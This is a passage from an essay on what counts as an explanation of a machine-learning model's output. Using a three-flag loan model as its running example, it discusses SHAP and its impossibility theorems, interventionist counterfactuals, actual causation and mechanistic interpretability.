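| Low income (L) | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Missed payment (M) | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| High-default postcode (P) | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both columns add up to 0.8, the gap between her output (1) and the average output (0.2), so we cannot use the sum to decide which is right. Interventional values reflect how the output changes when someone changes a flag and reruns the model, which is causal relevance, at least within the model's computation. Conditional values instead reflect statistical relevance, or what an observer learns from a flag, including what they can infer from it about other flags.

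Conditional values are also cruder than Salmon's model. Salmon's partition gives the postcode no role, because income screens it off. The conditional score averages over different orders of revealing the features, including those where postcode comes before income, so postcode keeps some of its spurious relevance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that two earlier papers found conditional SHAP giving large scores to completely irrelevant features.

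Suppose instead that every low-income applicant, and nobody else, lived in a high-default postcode. The rule "low income and missed payment" and the rule "high-default postcode and missed payment" would then refuse exactly the same people. Under both rules, conditional values would be 0.15 each for income and postcode and 0.50 for the missed payment. Interventional values would be 0.35 for whichever of income and postcode the rule uses and zero for the other.

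The interventional version is better suited to the question "why did the model give this output?", because it distinguishes the two rules, which compute different things. But it does so only by running the model on people who don't exist, such as low-income applicants outside the high-default postcodes. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features are always equal in the data, someone can alter a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to produce the desired interventional scores without changing any prediction about a real case.

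Neither version of SHAP satisfies people who want scores to track the real-world outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a critique of current methods, reports that both versions, along with LIME and several other methods, assign importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose holiday bonuses inflate the incomes a lender records in December. The month alone does not predict who will repay, but a good model uses it to correct the income figure. If the aim is to explain the model, giving the month a score seems right, because the model uses it. Salmon's partition would probably include the month too, since it changes the probability of repayment among people with the same recorded income. But the score would mislead someone who read it as a sign that December applicants are riskier.

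*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and recommends that anyone who publishes scores also report the value function and reference population used to compute them.

### What the scores cannot reveal

People often read a positive score as advice: if income counted against me, a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorems cover any attribution method with two properties:

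- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output over some baseline population.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Conditional Shapley values violate linearity when features are correlated, because they can then credit one feature for another's function.

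The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline population must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorems therefore don't cover the yes/no loan model, but they would cover a network that takes income in dollars as an input.

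For example, suppose a network computes a probability of approval from income alone. It returns 0.5 for this applicant and slightly more for someone earning slightly more. Completeness requires her income's score to equal 0.5 minus the average output. The average might be 0.3 if the network returns low probabilities for people with very different incomes, giving a score of +0.2, or 0.7 if it returns high probabilities for them, giving a score of −0.2. A small raise would increase her probability of approval by the same amount in both cases.

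Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model in the class has both. So a user who sees only the score cannot reliably tell a model in which more income helps from one in which it hurts. Whatever rule the user follows, the worst-case chances of correctly recognising each kind of model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst-case result, but two further findings count against relying on real models to behave better than contrived ones. For a simple family of one-variable polynomials with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the model's slope in between a quarter and a half of cases. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They tested whether the scores showed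 which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range and running the model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output in each direction), sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

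The scores are still correct as comparisons with a population. The applicant's 0.35 for low income describes how her case differs from the average applicant's. Someone who wants to know what a change would do can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of more than 1% with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. A lender can easily do that many runs, but an applicant usually cannot run the model at all.

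### Attempts at repair

One response is to learn more about the model first. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone would have allowed. By this modest standard, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of cases in tiny regions where its predictions don't affect the applicant's scores, but a shallow tree has too few branches to do this. If the applicant knows that the lender uses a shallow tree, she can use her scores of 0.35, 0.45 and 0 to exclude, for instance, a rule that refuses everyone with a missed payment, which would have given that flag a score of 0.6 and the other features 0.

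The same pattern holds for several other methods, but not for anchor rules that hold without exception. Such a rule remains informative however deep the tree is, because it settles the output for everyone it covers. If the rule holds for only 95% of cases, it can stop being informative in a deep tree. The certainty of formal explanations therefore has some value, though it takes a lot of computation.

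Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are at fault. They prove that any sufficiently well-behaved method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused features a score of zero must approximate the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, with an error that depends on how curved the model is. They keep only linearity and build scores from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With one natural choice of scores for these functions, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary.

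Averaged over the lender's applicants, this would give 0.4 for low income, 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.2 for the postcode. The last figure is the overall refusal rate, so a reader has to know that 0.2 means "no effect". The impossibility theorem no longer applies once the method drops completeness, but that does not make the method good at the tasks SHAP failed. An average at her present income still doesn't show whether a higher income would help.

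Another proposal is to score groups of features together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves that group scores can succeed on them. In the loan model, low income and missed payment as a pair would get an interventional score of the full 0.8. This matches Salmon's cell and is closer to the rule than the separate scores of 0.35 and 0.45, which don't show that neither flag alone leads to refusal.

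*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) adds a problem that arises when a developer retrains the model. If two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can differ in which one they rely on more. A faithful ranking of the features must then change from model to model, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models or leave the pair unranked. Caraker and colleagues checked their four-line proof with the proof software Lean. In their example of a credit model, income and the debt-to-income ratio swap places as the most important feature in about half of 20 retrainings. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

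They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. In the variant where income and postcode always coincide, averaging equally over the two equivalent rules would give each of those flags a score of 0.175. This average is a sensible summary of what the data support, but a poor answer to someone refused by a particular model, because that model used only one of the two flags.

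### Why Salmon moved on

Averaging cannot show which factor caused the outcome, and Salmon's own model has the same weakness with whole causal structures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different causal structures can produce exactly the same pattern of statistical relevance. For example, B screens off A from C both when A causes B and B causes C, and when B is a common cause of A and C.

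The lender's records fit two causal structures. Living in a high-default postcode may lower people's incomes, for example because jobs there are scarce, and their low incomes may then lead to refusals. Or low incomes may push people into cheaper postcodes and separately lead to refusals. In both cases, postcode is correlated with refusal and income screens it off. But moving house might eventually help an applicant in the first case and would not in the second. No amount of additional data on these three flags and the refusals would show which structure is right.

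By 1984 Salmon had given up defining explanation in purely statistical terms. He held instead that causes explain, and that statistical relevance is evidence of those causes.

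## Explanation as what would have changed the outcome

If causes explain, as Salmon came to think, we need to know what makes something a cause. James Woodward argued in 2003 that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. On this view, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different.

An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only by way of X. Suppose researchers want to know whether living in a high-default postcode lowers people's incomes, and they can run a housing lottery. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's four conditions, which the lottery would have to meet:

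- The intervention causes X. (The lottery makes people move.)
- It overrides X's usual causes. (Winners live where the lottery puts them, whatever they earned before.)
- It affects Y only through X. (A cash prize would break this condition, because cash could raise incomes directly.)
- It is statistically independent of Y's other causes. (The organisers can't favour people who are about to get a raise.)

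If winners and losers then earn different amounts, the postcode affects income. The lender's records could never have shown whether it does. The causal claim can be true even if nobody holds the lottery, because it is only about what would happen if someone did.

Intervening on a model is much easier. Anyone who can run the loan model can edit one flag in the applicant's record and see the new output.

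| Change to her record | Output |
|---|---|
| None | refuse |
| Remove the low income | approve |
| Remove the missed payment | approve |
| Remove the postcode flag | refuse |

The applicant's income and missed payment are difference-makers, meaning that changing either one while holding the other factors fixed would have changed the outcome. Changing her postcode would not have, even though the lender refuses people with that postcode flag four times as often.

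According to Woodward, explaining why Y has the value y takes more than listing causes. It requires a generalisation relating changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X actually has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y when an intervention sets X to x, and it must correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value of X.

The rule "refuse exactly when there is a low income and a missed payment" easily meets the conditions. The premise that caused trouble for Hempel, "the model refuses everyone with all three flags", does not, because it does not cover people who lack a flag. But "refuse exactly when all three flags are present" arguably does meet them. It is wrong about only 40 of every 1,000 applicants, and it correctly predicts that this applicant would have been approved without the missed payment. Buijsman grants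 that the conditions are very minimal and uses a separate measure, depth, for the remaining differences between explanations.

### What makes an explanation deeper

A generalisation is invariant to the extent that it keeps holding when someone changes its variables or the background conditions. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed that an explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. The three-flag rule gives a wrong answer if we remove the applicant's postcode flag, while the two-flag rule is right about all eight combinations of flags. The statistic that the lender refuses 80% of people with a missed payment and the postcode flag is hardly invariant, because giving the postcode flag to everyone with a missed payment would not change any decisions.

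Counting correct answers isn't enough to judge an explanation. The eight-row table of the loan model lets a reader answer the same questions as the two-flag rule, and a neural network's full function lets a reader answer every question about its outputs. Buijsman therefore also asks how abstract an explanation's variables are. In an example of Woodward's, a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers the other shades. Similarly, "low income and missed payment" is more abstract than the full row of the table, which adds a postcode.

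Abstraction can go too far. "The pigeon pecked because it was presented with something stimulating" is a worse explanation if "stimulating" can mean red, food, a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the brain. Buijsman excludes such explanations by preferring variables that include only what is relevant to the case at hand.

The last two criteria are accuracy and breadth, and breadth includes how many different models a generalisation covers. One image classifier recognised a fish called the tench partly from the fingers in photos, because anglers often hold the fish when they are photographed with it. Buijsman considers it a deep explanation that training rewards a model for using any feature that correlates strongly with the right label, since this also covers hiring software that rejects women. That explanation is useful, but it mainly explains why a model has its rule, and the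 refused applicant may only want to know how the rule applied to her record.

In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi treat the choice among explanations as a trade-off between accuracy, simplicity and relevance. In their idealised game, players ask and answer questions about a prediction over several rounds, at different levels of detail. They look for explanations that can't be improved in one of these three respects without getting worse in another. For example, "refuse exactly when there is a missed payment" is simpler than the loan model's real rule but is right about only 800 of every 1,000 applicants, so neither is better on both simplicity and accuracy. Relevance depends on what the person asking could do with the answer, which is why the framework borrows from decision theory.

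Watson and Floridi prove that, under certain conditions, the players in their game almost surely find the best available set of explanations in a manageable number of steps. In many cases of interest, no hidden variables influence a model's output, which makes the search easier. Causal research on people rarely has that advantage. Someone must still choose from the set of explanations the game produces.

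### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people much less than a generalisation. In their example, a lender tells a person with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. An algorithm can find such a statement by solving

arg min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

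The terms are as follows:

- x is the person's actual record, and x′ is the altered record that the algorithm is looking for.
- f is the trained model, whose weights stay fixed while the algorithm adjusts the record.
- y′ is the desired output, so the squared term is zero when the altered record gets exactly that output.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records, which keeps the change small.
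- λ sets how heavily a miss counts. The algorithm solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y′.

Most of the difficulty lies in the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where the sum runs over the features k. MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical person is from the median on that feature. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is $10,000 for income and $2,000 for debt. Raising someone's income by $5,000 then costs 0.5, and cutting their debt by $2,000 costs 1. If either change would get the loan, the algorithm returns the one about income. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

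Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the change that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search produced impossible earlier grades, such as −1.6 and 8.4, and fractional values for race. With the weighted distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, it left earlier grades unchanged. White students then got a statement about their exam score, while Black students got one that changed both their exam score and their race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race.

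The weighting fails for some features. In the loan data, 60% of applicants have no missed payment, so the median absolute deviation of the missed-payment flag is zero and the formula divides by zero. For yes/no flags like this one, counting how many have changed is simpler.

### Equally near alternatives

By that count, the refused applicant has two equally near counterfactuals, one with a higher income and one without the missed payment, and the formula gives no reason to choose between them. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest giving people a varied set of the counterfactuals it finds.

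A decision can have far too many counterfactuals to offer them all. If a model approves a loan for anyone with at least ten favourable answers to 20 yes/no questions, an applicant with five could get the loan by changing any five of the other 15 answers, which makes 3,003 equally near counterfactuals. Someone has to select a few, and a lender could pick those that leave out an embarrassing factor. Even an honest selection can hide such a factor. Researchers often restrict the search to changes people can make, which rules out changes to age or race.

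If a counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of what the decision depended on.

*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) examines the same limitation using Woodward's definition of a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y or its probability while all the other variables stay fixed at some value. Baron concludes that the standard method can identify real causes of a model's output but does not reliably identify all of them. An applicant who is told only about her missed payment has partial causal understanding. To have full understanding, she would need to know every cause and mistake nothing else for one. Baron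 thinks she needs full understanding before deciding whether to contest the refusal.

Baron proposes supplementing the search with the interventionist framework. Applying the framework to the loan model takes eight runs. It is harder with many features, because a feature counts as a cause if it makes a difference under at least one setting of the others. Ruling a feature out therefore means showing that it makes no difference under any setting.

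Buijsman's more basic complaint is that a counterfactual alone explains very little. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "If the Earth had had a certain greater mass, the window would not have broken" may be true, but it helps only someone who can work out that stronger gravity would have pulled the ball down early. "You would have got the loan with a higher income" seems better because we assume a rule about income and borrowing. With a complex model, the rule we assume may be wrong. One image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana" but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) similarly argues that a satisfactory explanation needs a causal equation as well as the counterfactuals it supports.

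Even methods that supply rules can leave some outcomes unspecified. LORE, a method that explains single decisions, can return a rule that denies credit to a young clerk with an income of 800 and no car. It can add that an income above 900 would have led to approval, without giving the outcome at 850.

The experiments that Buijsman cites support the complaint better than the remedy. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the important factor or at predicting the system's behaviour. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting. Each rule covered a single decision, so the rules may have been too narrow to help with other decisions.

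### When no single change is enough

Suppose the lender switches to a stricter rule and refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment. The same applicant has both. If we remove either one, the model still refuses her because of the other. If we tested for causes by changing one flag at a time, we would have to say that neither caused the refusal, and that both are as irrelevant as her postcode.

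Philosophers call this overdetermination. It already occurs under the original rule, where 300 of every 1,000 applicants have neither a low income nor a missed payment. The lender would still have approved any of these applicants if they had only one of the two.

In 2005 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular outcome, that deals with such cases. A fact is an actual cause of an outcome if:

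1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome would depend on the fact under some setting of the other variables, even one that differs from how things were. With the fact in place, the outcome must still occur under that setting, and it must go on occurring if any of the other variables return to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

To test whether the applicant's low income is a cause of her refusal, we set her missed payment to "no". The model then refuses her with a low income and approves her without one, so her low income is a cause. The same test shows that her missed payment is also a cause. Her postcode is not a cause, because the output does not depend on it under any setting of the other inputs.

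In 2015 Halpern proposed a stricter version, in which we may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The applicant did miss a payment, so the refusal would have been reversed only by changing both the income and missed-payment flags, which makes the pair the cause.

| Flag | Changing one flag at a time | Halpern and Pearl (2005) | Halpern (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
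| Missed payment | not a cause | cause | part of a cause |
| High-default postcode | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

The 2005 version captures that either flag alone would have been enough to get her application rejected, and the 2015 version captures that she would have had to change both. Anyone who knows the rule knows both of these facts, which seems a good reason to side with Buijsman and give people the rule where possible.

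It also shows that Buijsman's preference for specific variables can mislead. If the applicant had a low income but no missed payment, "because of your low income" would be a better answer than "because of your low income or a missed payment". But she also missed a payment, so mentioning only her income wrongly suggests that earning more would have been enough.

### Whether editing an input is a causal intervention

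Woodward's definitions are about causes, and a model may not contain any. Erasmus and colleagues describe both feeding a mammogram into a network and the operations that follow as causal processes. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) disagrees with them and with the causal framework in Buijsman (2022).

The argument is that a machine-learning model is a mathematical object. Developers fit a function to data, and many explanation methods analyse that function directly, for example by calculating its slope. The same model can also run on many computers. If one of them has a faulty chip and gives a different answer, we say the computer failed to run the model correctly, not that the model changed. On this view, the model is an abstract specification and, unlike the computer, has no causes or effects.

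Buijsman still keeps most of Woodward's theory. The output depends on the input, in that a different input could give a different output, and one can restate the four conditions on interventions without the word "cause". To find what the loan model would return for a different record, one only has to evaluate the same function on that record. This doesn't require supposing anything impossible, such as 2 + 2 equaling 5, which is what can make counterfactuals about mathematics seem puzzling.

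The harder problem is that explanations have a direction. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the flagpole's shadow. We can calculate the height from the shadow and the angle just as easily, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Causation sets the direction here, but mathematical relations can often be read both ways, and the algorithm of Wachter and colleagues starts from a desired output and works back to an input.

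Some philosophers reply that an output usually does not determine the input. In the loan model, "approve" is compatible with six of the eight rows. Marc Lange objects that the reverse question often has a single answer once we add enough detail. Buijsman agrees, since a counterfactual search with a precise enough distance measure returns one nearest input. He instead bases the direction of explanation on the order of execution. Any computer that runs the model reads the input before it calculates the output, and changing the output by hand would leave the input unchanged.

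This answer is plausible, but it moves much closer to the causal view, because the direction of explanation now comes from what physical computers do. It also doesn't cover every explanation of a model's behaviour. For example, when two groups have different repayment rates, a theorem shows that a lender's model generally can't give both groups the same approval rate, the same rate of correct approvals and the same rate of correct refusals. The theorem explains why developers keep facing this trade-off, and it doesn't depend on any order of execution. Buijsman accepts that such explanations may get their direction from another source.

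Which view is right matters little to the applicant, because both give the same answer to every question about what a properly working model would have returned. They differ if a memory fault turned her approval into a refusal. The function would still entail "approve", so only the computer's physical state could explain the result she received. The lender's refusal is also an event, so explaining it requires at least one causal premise, that the lender acts on the model's output.

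### From the model to the world

A dependence in a model can run in the opposite direction from the real one. If a program estimates a flagpole's height from its shadow, the program's output depends on the shadow, but the real shadow depends on the pole. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, point out that researchers in causal inference and in explainable AI share the core idea of a counterfactual but use and interpret it differently. What the model would return if a loan applicant's income were higher is a separate question from whether she would repay if it were higher, and running the model answers only the first.

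Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is link uncertainty, not the model's opacity. Sullivan uses this term for a lack of evidence "supporting the link that connects the model to the target phenomenon". On this view, scientists can learn about a disease from an opaque network if they have good evidence connecting the network to the disease.

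Beisbart replies in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that strong evidence of a link may only show that a model tracks correlations accurately. Suppose the lender follows its borrowers for years and finds that people with both flags default exactly as often as it expected. Unstable employment might still lower their incomes and make them miss payments and later default. The two flags would then predict default without causing it. According to Beisbart, someone who merely trains and runs a successful network usually can't tell whether it contains an explanation of what it predicts, and so can't use one.

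Experiments on a model can still yield evidence about causes. Beisbart discusses a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model on climate data and ran it with and without the human contribution to warming. Only the run with this contribution reproduced the observed rise in temperature. Inferring a cause from this result is sound if the model tracks the relevant connections accurately and changing the input does not also change another cause that the model leaves out. Climate scientists have independent reasons to believe that both conditions hold, but a lender with three flags per applicant does not.

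Even better tools for extracting causal structure still require this prior knowledge. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, reports that researchers can build models specifically to infer causes, but only by adding causal assumptions. With data on only two variables, for instance, an independence test can't show which one causes the other. A causal diagram extracted from an ordinary predictive model will often miss common causes, so Buijsman treats it as a starting point for further work.

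### Advice that has to work outside the model

The difference between changing a model's input and changing an applicant's circumstances matters most when a lender offers recourse, or advice on how to get a different decision next time. The counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues assume that all other variables stay constant. It is easy to change one value in a record and leave the rest alone, but applicants often can't do this in their lives because features cause one another.

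Advice can overstate the change needed when it assumes that changing one feature leaves the others fixed. For example, a lender might approve anyone whose income and savings total at least $100,000. An applicant with $60,000 in income and $20,000 in savings would need another $20,000 in income if her savings stayed the same. But if she would save a quarter of any extra income, a $16,000 raise would be enough, because it would also add $4,000 to her savings.

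Advice based on this kind of explanation can fail when changing one input also changes another. A lender may tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income. If she can only earn more by changing jobs, and the lender's model refuses anyone who has changed jobs in the past year, she may follow the advice exactly and get another refusal.

Editing an applicant's record and rerunning the model can also miss advice that would have worked. Removing the postcode flag from the original applicant's record doesn't change the decision, but moving house could still get her the loan if her postcode keeps her income low. The model is the same whether or not her postcode affects her income, so rerunning it on edited records can't show whether moving would help.

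Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the variables as independent. They reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors. The second point is good because a clerk who mistypes one figure does not change the others. But it does not justify using counterfactuals as advice, though they do suggest combining related changes, such as a new career and the income it would bring.

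A lender that knew how all the features affect one another could give advice that reliably changes the model's output, but following that advice might not make applicants more likely to repay. Suppose an applicant can clear the missed payment from her record by closing an old account. She would then get the loan without being any better able to repay it. To avoid giving such advice, the lender would have to know what causes people to repay, and its model was not trained to identify those causes.

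## Explanation as the mechanism that produced the output

Editing an applicant's record shows which flags change a model's output, but not how the model gets from the flags to the output. Mechanists think an explanation has to describe the steps in between. Salmon took this view in 1984, after giving up the statistical-relevance model. On his causal-mechanical model, we explain an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where those processes met and changed one another.

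Salmon proposed that causal processes differ from other moving patterns in that only a causal process can carry a mark. A dent in a moving car stays with the car, but if a roadside post bends the car's shadow, the shadow regains its shape once it has passed the post.

A causal process can carry things that don't explain its outcome. In Christopher Hitchcock's example, a cue ball with blue chalk on it passes both momentum and a little chalk to the ball it hits, but only the momentum explains where the second ball goes. Similarly, the lender's computer reads the applicant's postcode flag along with the other two, so a trace of the physical processes behind the refusal would include a flag that made no difference to it.

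In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver moved the emphasis from processes to organised systems. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies their account to neural networks. A mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a phenomenon, from set-up to termination conditions. In a heart, the entities include chambers and valves, the activities include contracting and opening, and the phenomenon is pumping blood. In a network, the entities might be neurons and the activities their calculations. The set-up conditions would be the input and the stored weights, and the termination condition would be an output.

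Not everything inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour. Craver's test for what does, published in 2007, is mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if two things hold:

- Some intervention on the part's activity changes the behaviour.
- Some intervention on the behaviour changes the part's activity.

Neuroscientists stimulate a brain region to see whether memory changes, and they give people a memory task to see whether activity in the region changes. Critics object that nobody can change what a whole system does without also changing its parts, so the second kind of experiment does not meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. In a neural network, the practical equivalent of that second experiment is to change the input so that the output changes, then check whether the part's activity changes too.

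### One rule, two networks

The loan model's table lists its outputs but not the mechanism that produced them. Suppose two developers each build a small network that computes the table, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

The first network has one hidden neuron, which outputs L + M − 1, or zero if that is negative. The network refuses when this output is above 0.5. The second network has two hidden neurons, which output 1 − L and 1 − M, with negative values again replaced by zero. It refuses when the sum of these outputs is below 0.5. Neither network uses the postcode.

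| Applicant | First network: both flags present | Second network: income adequate | Second network: no missed payment | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| Low income only | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The first network's neuron passes Craver's test. If we force the neuron to zero while the network processes the refused applicant's record, the output becomes "approve". If we instead remove the missed payment from her record, the neuron's value falls from 1 to 0 and the output again becomes "approve".

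Every counterfactual about the three yes/no flags is the same for both networks, but the difference between their mechanisms matters when an input is no longer yes/no. Suppose a clerk starts entering the number of missed payments where the form used to ask only whether there were any. For someone with an adequate income and two missed payments, the first network computes 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and refuses. The second computes 1 and 0, which add up to 1, and approves. The lender could have predicted this from a description of the neurons, but not from the table of outputs.

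### The case for looking inside

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook base their argument on unfamiliar inputs like these. They accept that attributions and counterfactuals are useful in particular settings, but doubt that any number of them can show how a system works as a whole. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution could have highlighted the label without explaining why the model relied on it. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

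In the main example, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues studied how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves.

1. They generated images that strongly activate each neuron, and used these to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, such as neurons for lines or for curves.
2. They followed the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input. They found that simple edge filters feed into early lines, which in turn feed into lines and early curves, and finally into curves.
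3. They considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons respond only to particular curved objects. Artificial curves activated the neurons whatever their colour or fill, which counts against it.
4. One of them set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same plan. The copy responded to test images much as the original did.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the description of how it works is only a few sentences long. The hand-built copy is good evidence for that description, because a badly mistaken one would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. The copy shows that a network organised this way detects curves, but it does not rule out other descriptions that would have passed the same test.

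Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this practice into a definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it has four properties:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding product, which may add tools or a method for choosing words.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real things and not to convenient fictions.
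- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each intermediate layer match the model's. (A neuron's activation is the value it outputs for a given input.) The explanation "It checks whether both flags are present" is behaviourally faithful to both loan networks, but it describes the hidden neuron of only the first.

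Explaining an output by the mechanism that produced it assumes that people can understand what networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, present it as a conjecture, and argue that the field's project is intractable without it. Kästner and Crook are hopeful partly because researchers who study networks have access that biologists lack. These researchers know every weight in a network and can perform any experiment on it with complete precision.

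### Mechanism or mathematics

Páez denies that a network contains either laws or a real mechanism. On this view, the entities and activities in a mechanistic explanation have to be real parts of the world, and a network is only mathematics.

Rabiza takes a similar worry seriously. Craver's standards for a complete mechanistic explanation require structural detail at every level, but a description of a network usually omits the hardware. Computers also rarely devote a physical component to each neuron. They run the network as operations on large tables of numbers, so a neuron, unlike a heart valve, is not a lasting physical part.

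Rabiza replies that a description can leave out physical detail and still be about a mechanism. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver call such descriptions mechanism sketches. A description of a network specifies what any machine running the network must be able to do, such as keep certain values distinct and combine them in a certain order. Many kinds of hardware can meet those requirements. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that mechanisms come in levels, none of which is the only real one. For example, a biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity, and then explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels.

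This answer seems adequate for a running network. When a researcher overwrites an activation, a number in a computer's memory changes, and the computer then does something different. The answer is weaker for a network that nobody has run, because such a network has no activities. But someone who asks why the lender refused her is asking about a computer that did run.

### Testing a claim about the inside

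A mechanistic claim needs a candidate part, an intervention and a prediction. The candidate is often a circuit, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as a minimal part of the network's graph of neurons and connections that performs a given task. Researchers may find candidates by observation, for example by noting which inputs activate a neuron. Observation cannot show that the rest of the network uses the neuron, so they then intervene. They may ablate the part (remove its contribution) or patch it (replace its activation with the one it had on another input).

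To interpret the results, researchers compare the network with an algorithm that people can read. The theory behind this comparison is causal abstraction. A map assigns groups of neurons to the variables of the algorithm, and the algorithm abstracts the network if corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. For an applicant x and a second applicant x′, the test is whether

network's output on x, with the neurons' activations taken from x′ = algorithm's output on x, with the variable's value taken from x′

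The share of such swaps in which the two sides agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

We can compare the second loan network with this algorithm: check whether income is adequate, check whether the payment record is clean, and refuse if both answers are no. Let x be the refused applicant and x′ someone with a low income and no missed payment. We run the network on x′ and record that the "no missed payment" neuron has the value 1. Then we run the network on x, but overwrite that neuron's 0 with the recorded 1. The two neurons now add up to 1, so the network approves. The same swap in the algorithm gives "income inadequate, record clean", so it also approves. The network and the algorithm agree on every other swap as well, so the accuracy is 100%.

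This algorithm does not fit the first network, which has only one hidden neuron for two variables. But a coarser algorithm with one intermediate variable, "both flags are present", fits both networks. It refuses when that variable is true. In the second network, we assign the two neurons jointly to this variable and read it as true when both neurons are zero. Every swap again gives the predicted result.

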